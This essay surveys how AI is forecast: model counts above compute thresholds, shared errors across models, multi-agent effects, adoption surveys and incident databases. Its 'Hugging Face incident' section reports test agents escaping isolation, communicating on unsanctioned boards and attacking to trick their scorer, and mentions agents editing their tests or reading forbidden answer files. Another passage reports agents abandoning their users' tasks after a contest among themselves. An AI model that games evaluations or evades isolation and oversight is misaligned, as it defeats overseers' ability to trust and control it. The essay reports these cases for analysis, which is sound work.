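Researchers have tried to forecast how many models will exceed certain amounts of training compute, mainly because some laws apply only to models above a threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US export rule, since withdrawn, used 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the total compute that developers will use for training each year, divides it among large and small models in roughly the proportions of past years, and counts the models above each threshold.

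Kumar and Manning expect 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026 (90% interval 51 to 119) and 24 above 10²⁶ (12 to 38). For the end of 2028, their intervals are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. They checked the method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this was not a true backtest because they had also used data from those years to fit it.

A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), is close to the first, with about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. When Epoch varied its assumptions about investment and competition, the figure ranged from 10 to 80. Both forecasts extend past patterns in how developers allocate compute, so they would probably err in the same direction if those patterns changed.

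In the early years, Epoch AI's count depends most on how many models use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Past data are a poor guide to this number because the historical median is three a year and the upward trend is weak. Epoch's scenarios for 2030 therefore range from 3 to 56, with 11 in the middle scenario. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 a year up to 2028 under a similar definition. The two forecasts agree better on the total count than on the number of models near the frontier, but the number near the frontier matters more for the maximum. Several of those models may come from one developer, so fifteen models may represent fewer than fifteen independent attempts.

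Even the number of existing models is uncertain. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, including two it estimates to be above 10²⁶, and could not rule out that another 22 belong on the list. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer doesn't disclose enough information, Epoch often infers training compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute. About a third of the listed models are within a factor of 2.2 of the 10²⁵ threshold. The list also ends around mid-2025, so it can't yet be used to score either forecast.

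### Failures that models share

Even a forecaster who predicts every system's average error rate perfectly can't work out from those rates how many people will find no system that works for them. Suppose three voice assistants each fail to understand 20% of speakers. The share of speakers with no working assistant is 20% if all three fail the same people, 0.8% if their failures are independent, and zero if they fail different people.

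*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measures how often commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon fail on the same inputs. It uses records from 2020 to 2022 covering eleven datasets and three tasks, with three competing systems for each task. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. The table shows one dataset for each task. I calculated the figures for independent errors by multiplying the three systems' error rates.

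| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Recognising spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Judging whether a review is positive (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improving individual models did little to reduce the number of cases that every system got wrong. Amazon's system for judging reviews cut its error rate on the WAIMAI dataset by 2.5 percentage points in a year, which came to 303 corrected cases, but none of these were cases that both competitors had also got wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues examined, cases that every other system had got wrong made up 27% of those that could have been corrected but only about 10% of those that were. Someone who forecast shared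 failure from falling error rates would have underestimated it.

Failures may coincide because some cases are harder than others or are mislabelled, even if the companies built their systems in completely different ways. Toups and colleagues reply that the examples they looked at were not difficult for people to label. For a forecaster, the cause matters less than whether the overlap will last, and three years of data on older systems can't show whether it will for language models.

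*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

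When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. In the regression for the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate.

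These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. People who misunderstand a question also tend to choose the same wrong answer. And if the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Still, the pattern suggests that as models improve, a second model's opinion may become less useful than that model's accuracy implies.

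Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm used a language model to rank the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms instead chose applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, about 20% got none, which is far below 75% but more than sixty times the rate for independent choices.

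Shared errors can also distort the data behind a forecast. Many researchers use one language model to grade other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge inflates the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. It also marks down better models on questions it gets wrong. Replacing the judge partway through a series could therefore cause a jump in scores unrelated to the models being tested.

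### When agents respond to one another

Models can share errors even if they never interact. AI agents that exchange messages can also change one another's behaviour, so we may learn little about the group by testing one agent alone. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language-model agents play a naming game in pairs. Two agents each chose a name and succeeded if they chose the same one, then played again with other partners. A common name emerged even though no agent saw the whole population. Groups could also develop a strong preference for one name when the agents had shown no such preference individually, and a committed minority could replace the established name with another.

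A simple model, not taken from the experiment, shows how this can happen. Suppose each agent copies the majority choice of three others. If a share p of agents use name A, the share in the next round is 3p² − 2p³. Starting from 55%, the share rises to 57%, 61%, 66% and 74%, and after eight rounds it exceeds 99%. Starting from 45%, it falls below 1% just as fast. We couldn't predict which name would win from a test that measured each agent's preference to within 5 percentage points, although we could safely predict that one of them would.

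Critics of the experiment suspect the models were reproducing results about naming games from their training data. Ashery and colleagues disagree in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), but say more work is needed. If the critics are right, the experiment is weaker evidence of how groups of agents would behave in unfamiliar situations. A naming game is also far simpler than the work companies want agents to do.

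In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions to translate one shared program, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. In one run, copies of Claude Mythos 5 realised that the others were not hostile and held a contest to see whose version ran best. The winner kept the program, and the losers gave up on what their users had asked for.

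The three users' instructions conflicted, so at most one user could have got what they wanted, whatever the agents did. A forecaster who multiplied an agent's solo success rate, say 90%, by three would expect 2.7 successes. The forecaster could find this error from the instructions alone, but how the agents resolve the conflict depends on the model. Mythos 5 coordinated better than earlier models, so results from groups of older agents would have been a poor guide to groups of newer ones. Anthropic also warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted outcomes for a whole system.

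### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a much larger case of agents influencing one another. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

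Adding up the agents' individual results would miss how they worked as a group. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others, and a few handed out hundreds of assignments. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even very long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also reports that agents became more capable by using what others had shared.

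METR's account has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

Researchers could probably have predicted the motive from tests on single agents. The designers of the hacking test estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. Researchers already knew that agents sometimes cheated. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes the typical case from six months earlier as a single agent that changed the tests it had to pass or opened answer files it was not supposed to see.

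The scale would have been much harder to predict. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, initially misjudged how many agents took part, how much they communicated and how willing they were to help each other. Her surprise doesn't prove that nobody could have predicted it. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. This was a clear warning for anyone with access to the records, but it came from watching many agents together.

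Small tests also miss rare behaviour that is likely to appear in a large group. If one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board, there is a 99% chance that no agent would do so in a test of 100, but an 86% chance that at least one would in a run of 20,000. In this case the behaviour may have been fairly common, because agents had started another board five hours before the main one.

Once a board exists, its growth depends on recruitment. If each agent that joins recruits 0.9 others on average, one founder leads to a group of about ten, but at 1.1 the group can grow into the hundreds. That difference would determine whether the result was a curiosity or a major incident, but a tester would find it hard to detect.

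A better test would show a single agent a realistic message board and measure whether it joins in. At Hugging Face, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack, so such a test might have given a clear warning. But the tester would have had to think of including a message board. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* recommends studying groups of agents in long, realistic settings, where testers might see behaviour they did not anticipate.

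### Changes after release

A model's abilities also change after its developer tests it, because other people add tools, train it further and learn to use it. On SWE-bench Verified, a better scaffold nearly doubled the score of the same version of Claude. Running several copies together can also help. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes products that do this as more reliable than single copies, partly because they use more computation. Claude Research, a tool for long research questions, uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one. A forecast of what the model can do on release day would miss these gains, and someone forecasting its use would have to guess how many people will pay for them.

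Further training can change a model greatly without adding to the count of large models. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. That makes sense for counting large training runs. But R1 was a reasoning model, and such a count would not have shown the arrival of reasoning models, which is the most likely structural break in the capability trend.

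Users adapt as well, and this can make an improving model look worse. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and 80% of the tasks people give it are easy. Its overall success rate is 80%. The next version succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, so people trust it with more hard tasks, which rise to 60% of the total. The overall success rate falls to 74%, even though the new version is better at both kinds of task.

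Users can also get better results than any single model's score suggests by switching models when one fails. If two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and their failures are independent, someone who can recognise a bad answer and try the other model succeeds 91% of the time. If both fail on the same questions, switching doesn't help. The benefit of having many models therefore depends on how much the models' failures overlap, which Toups and Kim measured, and on whether users can tell when an answer is wrong.

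### When the whole is steadier than its parts

Some figures for the whole field are easier to forecast than figures for its parts. In Owen's test, the typical error for a combined benchmark score was a third of the error for individual tasks. Similarly, the best result among 20 independent developers has a standard deviation about half that of any one developer's result. It may therefore be easier to predict how good the best model will be than how good a particular company's next model will be, or which company will lead.

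Model counts offer some support for this view. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly, but Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number within a factor of ten of the largest training run hardly changes from year to year. Epoch AI found no clear trend since 2010 in how developers divide training compute between large and small models, although the division varies enough between years to change the predicted count by up to a factor of two. It reports that its method did fairly well in backtests five years ahead, despite large changes in AI over that period.

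This steadiness depends on errors having separate causes. If 20 developers' results are independent, the standard deviation of the best result is 0.53 times that of a single developer's result. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, the ratio rises to 0.80, which removes most of the reduction.

Interaction between agents can completely remove the predictability that comes from averaging over many of them. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of breaking a rule and act independently, about 10 will break it, with a standard deviation of 3. If they all copy one agent, there is a 99% chance that none of them breaks the rule and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 100. A forecaster who knew only the average would expect 10 violations and see either 0 or 1,000.

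For problems to average out well, the parts also need to be of similar size. If four providers serve 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of users, problems that affect all of one provider's users average out only as well as they would across 2.8 equal providers. Even if thousands of firms buy from these four providers, a forecaster who treated each firm as a separate source of error would publish an interval that is far too narrow.

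## Predicting adoption from surveys, usage logs and revenue

Surveys by serious institutions give figures from 18% to 78% for how widely American businesses used AI at the end of 2025. The surveys measure different things. "Adoption" can mean that someone has used AI at all, that they use it regularly, or that it does a large share of their tasks. It can also mean the money a firm spends on AI, and many readers take adoption as a sign that the firm is producing more. These quantities grow at different rates, so a forecaster has to choose one before choosing data.

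*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from late 2025. The table combines the note's figures with an employment-weighted figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). Employment weighting counts a firm with 500 employees 500 times as heavily as a firm with one.

| Measure, late 2025 | Share |
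|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same question, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their job | 41% |
| Workers who used it every day in the past week | 12% |
| Firms whose executives report using AI, weighted by employment | 78% |

Measures of regular use are far lower than measures of any use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Firms also use AI narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

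### The Census series and its changed question

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, run every two weeks, is the best long record of AI adoption by firms. It covers 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups of 200,000, so each business gets the questionnaire about every twelve weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 businesses responded to each round.

From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% answered yes at first and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", which added firms that used it only for tasks such as marketing or accounting. The share rose to about 18%, and reached 22% by July 2026.

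Joining the two series creates a false jump. On the old question, 9.6% of firms used AI in September 2025. On the new one, 24.6% did in early October 2026. Treating these as one series gives 2.6-fold growth in a year, and extending that rate gives 63% of firms by October 2027. On the new question alone, the share grew from 18% to 24.6% in nine months. Extending that rate gives about 37% by the same date, and most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the change in wording.

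Rescaling the old series does not solve the problem, because there is more than one reasonable way to do it. Suppose the new wording turned 10% into 18%. If the new wording multiplies every figure by 1.8, the 3.7% of September 2023 becomes 6.7%, and adoption has since grown 3.7-fold. If it adds 8 points to every figure, the starting value becomes 11.7%, and adoption has only doubled. The effect also varied by industry. Allen found that reported use rose 47% between the two series in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, so a single multiplier for the whole economy would be wrong for both.

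A market forecast from June 2026 may contain this mistake. Daniel Research Group's *AI Adoption in US Business Is Growing* (2026) cites the Census survey for an estimate that 18.4% of businesses will use AI "to produce goods or services" in 2026, up from 11.2% in 2025. That wording comes from the old question, which the Bureau had dropped seven months earlier, but 18.4% is close to the results from the new one. The company may have had another basis for its estimate.

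The wording changed again after an executive order of September 2026 required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the Bureau has used the new term since the wave that began on 19 October, with a note giving the old one. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 24.2% of firms answered yes in that wave, compared with 24.6% in the previous wave, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%.

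That small fall in adoption appears only when firms that answered "don't know" are included. Without them, the share answering yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. One wave is too little to establish whether the new name caused the increase in "don't know" answers. But a forecasting question about the headline figure could have resolved the wrong way for a reason unrelated to AI use.

### Why the surveys disagree

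In the United States, large firms use AI more than small ones and employ most workers, so any survey that weights firms by employment, or samples workers directly, will show more adoption than a simple count of firms. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of firms but 56% of employment, while those with fewer than 50 make up 95% of firms but 27% of employment.

These differences in sampling and units explain less of the gap between the surveys than one might expect, although Allen considers them the most likely main cause. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the 78% from the survey of executives, so other causes must be large. Executives may know more about their firms' use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form, or they may feel pressure to report it. Firms may also take the Census question to cover only substantial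 use, because of the question's history.

How a survey asks a question can matter as much as what it asks about. The main European survey asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) applied that relationship to the 7% of American firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025, and estimated that 34% used it for any purpose.

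The new Census question allowed a test of that estimate, and the result was 17%. Starting from the 10% reported in October 2025 would have given a worse prediction, 45%. Economists at the St. Louis Fed suggest that a single general question misses uses that a list would bring to mind. That seems plausible, since Census supplements with more detailed questions also found higher adoption. Still, the relation between two questions in Europe did not predict well how two questions would relate in the United States.

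Surveys of selected groups can give much higher figures. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 business owners who had gone through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into core operations. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 88% of small businesses had used AI at some point and 44% used it frequently.

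The surveys don't always move together, so a forecaster can't ignore the differences in level. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), two-thirds of 313 Texas executives said in May 2026 that their firms used AI, the same share as in December. Over those months the national Census figure rose from about 17% to 20%. The Texas sample is too small to rule out a similar rise there, because random sampling alone gives an error of about 5 points either way.

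Which survey shows faster growth depends on whether growth is measured in percent or percentage points. On the old Census question, AI use among firms grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, while use at work among employees grew by 31% in the year to November. In percentage points, use rose more among employees, by 9.7 compared with 3.9 for firms.

### What firms expect to do

The Census Bureau also asks each firm whether it expects to use AI within six months. The answers are forecasts by the people who will make the decision, and there are now about three years of outcomes to compare them with.

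Firms at first overestimated how soon they would use AI. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), Bonney and colleagues reported that 5.4% of firms used AI by February 2024 and about 6.6% expected to within six months. That September, only about 5.7% were using it. Expectations then became a useful leading indicator. EIG, a research group that studies the American economy, found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, about six months before actual use started rising faster.

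Firms' more recent expectations have been close to actual use. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and Allen found that actual use was in line with that by the end of June. Late in 2025, over 20% expected to use it, and just over 21% did in the second quarter of 2026, according to the trade publication TechInformed. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 3 points. Finance and professional services firms still underestimated their own growth.

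*AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found the same pattern, with adoption first slower than expected, then faster, then close to expectations. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, reports that firms on average predicted their use to within 2 percentage points. Before the survey question changed, a forecast of no change could also have come that close, because the national figure typically rose by only one or two points in six months. Comparing expectations from mid-2025 with answers from early 2026 would make firms look too cautious, because the question's wording changed in between.

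The share of firms that say they will use AI within six months can differ from the share that do. Suppose 80 out of 100 firms don't use AI and each has a 5% chance of starting within six months. All 80 could sensibly answer no, yet we should expect four to start. Overconfident firms that answer yes and then don't adopt AI cause the opposite error, and the total is accurate only when the two errors cancel. The answers also cover only six months, so a planner looking two years ahead needs other evidence too.

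### The Bass model and its ceiling

For longer lead times, forecasters often use a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Its equation is:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so 1 − F is the share still to come. Each firm still to come adopts at a rate of p + qF, where p covers outside influences, such as advertising or news, and qF covers imitation, which grows as more of its peers adopt. To get the share of all firms that have adopted, we multiply F by a ceiling, the share of firms that will ever adopt. When p is zero, the model is a logistic curve, and it has the same weakness, which is that the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

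The Census figures on the old question show how serious this is. The table compares them with two Bass curves, one with a ceiling of 30% of firms and the other 80%. Both curves use p = 0.005 a year and pass through the values for September 2023 and September 2025, which requires q = 0.58 for the lower ceiling and q = 0.45 for the higher one.

| Date | Census, old question | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 80% |
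|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| September 2024 | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Early 2025 | about 7% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| September 2025 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| September 2026 | | 13.8% | 14.5% |
| September 2028 | | 22% | 29% |
| September 2030 | | 27% | 47% |

The two curves stay within about 0.1 points of each other over the two years of data, and both miss the real figures by much more than that. A year after the data ends, they are still less than a point apart, but by 2030 one forecast is 20 points higher than the other. The Census Bureau stopped asking the question before the curves separated, so its survey can't show which forecast was closer.

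Commentators who thought adoption had levelled off in late 2025 were implicitly assuming a very low ceiling. Willison recalls a chart by the investment firm Apollo showing use at companies with 250 or more employees falling from around 14% to 12% that summer. In November, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen one percentage point to 11%, and described business adoption as flatlining.

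When the survey asked the broader question, reported AI use at those large companies rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Use in production could have stalled while other uses grew, but we can't check because the survey no longer asks the old question. As a forecast of adoption in general, though, the plateau was wrong within a year. It was based on a few months of figures for a small group of firms, where sampling noise can easily hide a trend or create one.

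Groups that adopt early offer better evidence about the ceiling on adoption than the national curve does. Bonney and colleagues found that 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already used AI around the end of 2025, which rules out a 30% ceiling for firms like these. A 30% ceiling remains possible for the country as measured by the old survey question, because 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. In October 2026, 23.3% of firms that small reported using AI when asked the broader question. A national forecast depends heavily on whether the smallest firms will follow the largest, which can't be determined from a curve fitted to the national total.

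The model also assumes that the ceiling is fixed and that adopters never stop using the technology. Neither assumption suits AI very well. Better or cheaper AI models can make the technology worthwhile for firms that had no use for it before, which raises the ceiling. And the Census Bureau asks about use in the past two weeks, so a firm that tries AI in March and abandons it in May is no longer counted as a user.

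### Payments and usage logs

Purchase records avoid the problems that wording and memory cause in surveys. Ramp, which manages business spending, counts how many of its customers pay AI companies. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half did in September 2026, about twice the Census figure for the same time. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, which may explain much of the gap.

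Payment data miss some AI users, such as employees with free chatbot accounts and firms whose accounting software has gained AI features. The share of firms that pay for AI also doesn't measure how much they use it, because a firm with one subscription counts the same as a firm that spends millions.

Even exact data on a single supplier can be misleading about overall adoption. Among Ramp's customers, the share paying OpenAI stopped growing in late 2025 while the share paying Anthropic grew faster, and by October 2026 more of them paid Anthropic than any other provider in the index. Someone who forecast adoption from OpenAI's customer numbers alone would have expected a plateau in a year when overall adoption kept rising.

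AI developers can see what people do with their products in more detail than any survey can capture. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts samples of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by the kind of work involved and by whether people hand over a whole task or work through it with the model. Forecasters can use such logs to see which tasks people are starting to bring to AI, perhaps long before surveys cover them.

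A product's usage logs cover only the people who use it. They miss firms without AI, users of rival products, and firms that run open models on their own machines, so they can't provide the denominator for an adoption rate. Usage shares also change when the mix of customers changes. If programmers become a smaller share of users, the share of conversations about code falls, even if nobody changes their habits. Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 makes shifts like this likely in its own index.

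### Two company plans

Companies also disclose their growth plans, and two of these can now be compared with results. ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had planned. Anthropic planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth in a year, then reported that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026.

OpenAI's delay and Anthropic's unexpected growth are probably forecasting errors of similar size, although the second sounds much larger. If ChatGPT's weekly users were doubling every year, a seven-month delay would mean that the planned number was 1.5 times the actual number on the target date. If Anthropic's annualised rate of 80-fold comes from compounding one quarter's growth, the company roughly tripled in three months, compared with the 1.8-fold growth its plan implied. It was therefore about 1.7 times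 as large as planned after that quarter, even though its annualised growth was about eight times the plan.

The annual figure would be a poor forecast for the rest of the year because it assumes three more quarters like the first. Two plans are too few to show how accurate company plans are, and neither is a pure forecast. A company may set a user target to motivate staff and investors. When it plans capacity, it has to balance the cost of idle chips against the cost of turning customers away, so the plan may differ from the growth it thinks most likely.

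Revenue and user numbers can also diverge. Revenue is the number of customers times average use times price, so a few heavy users can account for most of it. Allen suggests that demand from a small number of fields, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the industry's investment. In that case revenue could keep growing quickly while most firms barely use AI, and a planner could infer little about one from a forecast of the other.

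### From use to output

Software developers have adopted AI heavily and leave good records of both their work and their finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but that software releases had risen by only 30%.

Both figures could be right if coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it takes 36% of the time, with the rest going to design, review, testing and decisions about what to build. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, a release takes 77% of the original time and a team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding became instant, the team could produce only 56% more. Some of the extra code may also be of little value, in which case the slow stages are only part of the explanation.

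Surveys of the whole economy find even smaller effects so far. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's winter 2025–26 supplement, 95.7% of answers on employment were "no change", with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Among firms that had adopted AI, 64% had changed nothing about the business to use it. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years.

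Knowing why a firm adopts AI doesn't make the effect on output much easier to predict. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with later production data for their industries. Where firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services, productivity later grew faster. But where they had wanted to automate work, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. These firms adopted AI well before ChatGPT, and industry-level data may not show what happened inside individual firms.

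Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Firms' answers to the Census question have recently been good predictions of whether they would use AI within six months. This is only weak support for the executives' view, which concerns the effects of AI over three years.

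## Predicting harm from incident records

Anyone forecasting the harm done by AI needs a forecast of how much people will use it. But use is only one of the three quantities behind a count of incidents:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting rate

Suppose that over two years the use of an AI system doubles, the share of harmful events that people report rises by half, and better safeguards cut the harm per use by a third. The number of reported events doubles (2 × 1.5 × 2/3 = 2), while the true number of harmful events, reported or not, rises by a third. Each use is a third less harmful, but someone who looks only at the reported number may conclude that the system has become twice as dangerous.

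Errors in the three quantities also multiply. If a forecaster can predict exposure and the reporting rate to within a factor of 1.5 each, and harm per use to within a factor of 2, the forecast of the count is accurate only to within a factor of about 2.5, even when the three errors are independent. Extending the trend in the count avoids forecasting the parts separately, but it works only while their combined rate of change stays the same. Even with a correct forecast of the count, a regulator couldn't tell from it whether AI was becoming safer.

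### What the databases count

Most incident forecasts rely on public databases built from news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two best known. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents around mid-2026. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

Part of this sixfold gap in incidents comes from how the two collect their material. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group them by event. The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news platform and uses language models to sort them. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may count a crash in March and the resulting lawsuit in June as two incidents. It also picks up articles that discuss a type of harm without describing a particular event.

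Databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system played a part. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, and classifies events that could plausibly have led to an incident as hazards. A self-driving car that narrowly misses a cyclist could therefore be an incident in one database and a hazard in the other.

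Neither definition specifies how to count harm that repeats or spreads. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many people or deployments. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and could reasonably count as one incident or as hundreds.

A trend can look very different depending on whether forecasters count incident entries or the instances of harm those entries describe. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. It estimated that these entries described 2 instances of harm for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase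 came from two entries about whole populations of users or chatbots. A forecaster could therefore start from sixfold growth by counting entries, or from more than five-thousandfold growth by counting estimated instances of harm.

### Six filters between an event and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a database. The table gives an invented example of an event failing each filter.

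| Filter | What has to happen | How an event can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | A rejected borrower never learns that a model misjudged her |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises AI's part in it | A hospital blames a nurse for a software error |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | A company deletes its logs after a month |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A legal settlement forbids the victim to talk |
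| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a small local newspaper covers the case |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | Nobody was hurt, and the database requires actual harm |

An event has to pass all six filters to reach the database, so small changes in the pass rates compound. If 60% of events passed each filter, 4.7% would reach the database. If the pass rate rose to 70% at every filter, 11.8% would, and the incident count would be 2.5 times as high without any change in harm.

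The filters also make some events more likely to be recorded than others. A shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in the United States is much more likely to be included than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises some postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each victim of the model may lack the money to pursue the case, and journalists may not write about it. If AI harm shifts from the first type to the second, the count could fall while the total harm grows.

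Detection remains a problem even when companies monitor their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that providers may be unable to detect harm spread thinly over many people, so its discovery depends on the people affected.

Incident records can show a trend in harm even if most harmful events go unreported. If a database always captured 5% of harmful events, its count would grow at the same rate as the harm. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that comparisons over time are more robust than absolute numbers. But the argument requires the filters that determine which events are recorded to stay the same, which is doubtful when public interest in AI is changing quickly.

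### A forecast of 6 to 11 times as many incidents

In January 2026, a team that had started its project at a forecasting hackathon projected that the AI Incident Database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030, which means annual growth of 43 to 62% over five years.

The team forecast the yearly total with Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of separate events. It added a hinge, a point where the growth rate may change, at about 2021, when the number of recorded incidents began to rise faster. A model of this type usually has the form:

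log λₜ = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − 2021)

Here λₜ is the expected number of incidents in year t. The last term is zero until 2021, so the expected count grows by a factor of e^b a year until then and e^(b+c) a year afterward. The team gave recent years more weight and scaled up the incomplete count for the latest year using the usual monthly pattern of reports.

A separate logistic regression predicted how the total would divide among seven types of harm, with each share between 0 and 100% and all seven adding up to 100%. Malicious use, misinformation and failures of system safety grew fastest. The team ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get 90% prediction intervals.

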